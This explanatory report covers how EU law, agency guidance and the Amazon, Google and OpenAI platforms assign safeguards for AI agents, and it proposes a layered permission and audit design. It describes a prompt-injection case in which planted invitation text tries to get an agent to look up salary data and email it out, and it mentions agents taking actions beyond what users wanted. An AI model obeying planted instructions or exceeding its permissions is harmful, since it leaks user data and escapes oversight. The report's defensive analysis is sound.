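The European Union's AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing rules for models and AI systems cover them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that when an agent is built on another firm's model, the law regulates the model and the agent separately, and different companies may be responsible for each.

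The model provider's obligations don't extend to the finished agent. According to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, a company that builds an agent and launches it under its own name may count as the agent's provider, while one that only uses an agent under its own authority is normally a deployer. The lamp seller could be both provider and deployer if it built the support agent itself.

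Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes amendments that took effect on July 27. The most consequential one postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The table combines the duties with the dates from the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025), which Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

| Party | Main duties | Date of application |
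|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Documentation and copyright rules; risk management if the model poses systemic risk | August 2, 2025 |
| Provider or deployer of a system that talks to people or generates content | Transparency | August 2, 2026, with a delay to December 2 for labeling content from some older systems |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Risk management, automatic event logs, information for deployers, and a design that lets people oversee and interrupt the system | December 2, 2027 for listed uses; August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
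| Deployer of a high-risk system | Following the provider's instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system, and keeping its logs | The same two dates |

The European Commission (2026) says that its own enforcement powers and those of national authorities began to apply on August 2, 2026.

The support agent is probably not high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives high-risk examples such as credit scoring and software that sorts job applications, and issuing a $60 refund resembles neither. The company still has transparency duties because the agent talks to customers. If the company used the same agent to rank warehouse job applicants, the high-risk rules could apply from December 2027. Surapani and colleagues note that the Act exempts some systems in the listed fields, such as those that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, but never those that profile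 people.

A model's degree of autonomy and tool use can help determine whether it counts as posing systemic risk. Providers of models that pose systemic risk have to consider how those models behave as agents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns these duties into more specific measures. AAIF reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere have signed the voluntary code. Its legal weight is limited because, as the European Parliament explains, companies can claim a presumption of compliance only by following official harmonized standards, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

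As Surapani and colleagues put it, the Act prescribes outcomes, such as traceability and oversight, and leaves the architecture open, so it doesn't determine where in the stack a check belongs. But the required outcomes rule out some designs. A consent screen at the start of a job doesn't let anyone interrupt the agent halfway through, so a high-risk system needs an enforcement point that can stop it while it is running.

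Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* describes advice based on a longer report by the cybersecurity agencies of the UK, the US, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The advice warns about agents with overly broad access to data and tools, and about actions that happen too fast for people to review. Agents often start with broad access. For example, an agent on a laptop can typically reach everything its user can, as Ableidinger (2026) notes in *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI*.

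In the United States, a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity center focuses on establishing what agents did. Surapani and colleagues report that it identifies gaps in authentication, governance and proof of who did what, and calls for logs that agents can't tamper with. The rules for payment cards and US health records already require audit trails, but they were written for a single application. When an agent issues a refund, the host, the gateway and the payments service may each hold a record, and somebody has to match them.

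### How three companies divide the work

Amazon Bedrock Agents is a service for building agents on models that Amazon hosts. Surapani and colleagues worked out from its documentation what each layer does. An agent runs under a service role, an identity whose permissions specify which models it may call, which files describing its tools it may read, and which document collections it may search. These permissions limit what a misled agent can reach. Each tool is a small program with its own policy, which names the role that may call it and can restrict access to one agent in one account. This policy protects the tool from unauthorized callers.

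Every call goes through a permission check, and Amazon's logs record it under the role, but not the customer or employee for whom the agent was acting. When one agent calls another, the second also works under permissions given to the role, which aren't automatically narrowed to what the task needs. Amazon's layers would establish that the support agent requested a refund, but not that Kim was entitled to one, so the lamp seller would have to write the $200 limit and the ticket check into its own tools.

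Surapani and colleagues note that Google's Vertex AI service ties credentials to individual tools, so a leaked credential for the mail tool can't be used to issue a refund. To catch calls that use the right tool in the wrong way, Google offers a policy engine with rules written in plain English. Google runs the engine, but the company deploying the agent has to write and test the rules and make sure the agent's traffic passes through the gateway.

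OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, divides the work differently because it often runs on a programmer's own computer. The sandbox guards against mistaken or hijacked commands that would damage other files or contact an outside server. Auto-review, the reviewer model, checks requests to leave the sandbox for actions that go beyond what the user wanted.

The user handles what is left, which is more than answering the agent's occasional questions. Most actions never reach the reviewer, so a harmful change to the project's own code can pass both layers. The user has to catch it when reading the finished work, or rely on tests. Amazon and Google leave the company to define what an agent may do, while OpenAI supplies a model to make much of that judgment. The user then has to accept the model's errors or keep answering the requests in person.

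### The layered design

Surapani and colleagues recommend a check in several places, each limited to what it can judge well:

- A guard near the model removes tools that the task clearly doesn't need.
- A wrapper around each tool validates the arguments.
- A gateway applies the company's policy for each resource.
- A sandbox limits the effects on the machine where the agent runs.
- The service confirms the final operation.

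Three other functions support these checks: each agent has its own identity, permissions shrink each time one agent passes work to another, and a log that agents can't alter records every decision. The Model Context Protocol already supplies part of this. Each token specifies the tool server it is for, and an agent can start with narrow permissions and request more only when a server responds that a call needs them.

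In the calendar example, where planted text in an invitation asks for salary information, the design blocks the attack at two points. The task only covers reading one week's meetings, so the salary lookup fails and the agent has nothing to send. The email to an outside address also fails because the task doesn't include permission to send. Neither refusal depends on recognizing the planted text as an attack. The user can then see what the agent tried to do and which content led to it, and either confirm the refusal or allow the action once.

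How much scrutiny an action gets depends on its consequences. Low-risk reads need only a narrow token and a log entry, while riskier operations need a check at the server. Payments, deletions, changes to permissions and messages to outsiders need a person's approval. The rule for messages doesn't suit the support agent, because all its replies go to outsiders. The company would have to let ordinary replies through after a server check and have a person approve only unusual ones, such as those with attachments.

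The design is a proposal based on published work, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Surapani and colleagues scored three reference setups against their requirements. One used the Model Context Protocol, one used Bedrock, and one had agents from two organizations working together. None limited how much information an agent can gather over many permitted calls. In the two-organization setup, even basic tracing failed, because each side kept its own logs and could verify only the agent it dealt with directly.

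### Cost, and the assumption that somebody else is checking

Adding layers takes work, and Surapani and colleagues observe that the owner of a tool server has to build the detailed checks, while much of the benefit goes to the companies whose agents call the server. They compare this with email authentication, which spread slowly because of a similar split. Layers also add delay. A check that considers the task, the source of the arguments and the chain of permissions may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and an attacker could overload it by triggering many borderline calls that need the full evaluation.

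Too much friction can also leave a company with less protection than before. If registering an agent takes three weeks, some developers will run one with their own keys and tell nobody. That agent bypasses the identity, gateway and audit layers. Adding a layer also doesn't always increase coverage. For example, guardscope's developers found that adding a gateway to a harness's permission system covered no additional paths.

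These objections are good reasons to build fewer layers in simple cases. For one organization with one agent and a fixed set of tools, Surapani and colleagues would start with identity, enforcement at each call, and logs. Rules for passing permissions between agents aren't needed until there is a second agent.

The other objection is that each party may relax because it expects another to catch the problem. Suppose three teams each run a check that catches 90% of improper refunds when the team treats it as the only check. If the misses are independent, 0.1% of improper refunds get past all three. But if each team relies on the other two and its own check slips to catching only half, 12.5% get through, which is more than the 10% that one careful check would miss.

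Splitting the work between developers and deployers can lead each to rely on the other's safeguards. A company may read that its model resists prompt injection and decide that its order database needs no access rules of its own, while the model's developer expects customers to restrict access to their data. Both may feel covered by a contract or compliance document even though neither has tested whether instructions planted in an email can reach the database through the model.

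The remedy is to assign each serious harm to one named team, which must stop it as if no other check existed. The payments team would be responsible for refunds over $200, since it controls the money. The team that runs the order database would protect the customer list, and the ticketing team would have to tell it whose ticket is open. Other layers can still help, but nobody may cite them as a reason to leave out the main check.

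The company can find out whether a team has been relying on another team's check by testing the first team's check with the others switched off. For example, staff could send a $201 test refund straight to the payments service, using a credential that skips the gateway. If the refund goes through, the payments team was relying on the gateway, and the company has only one of the two checks it thought it had.
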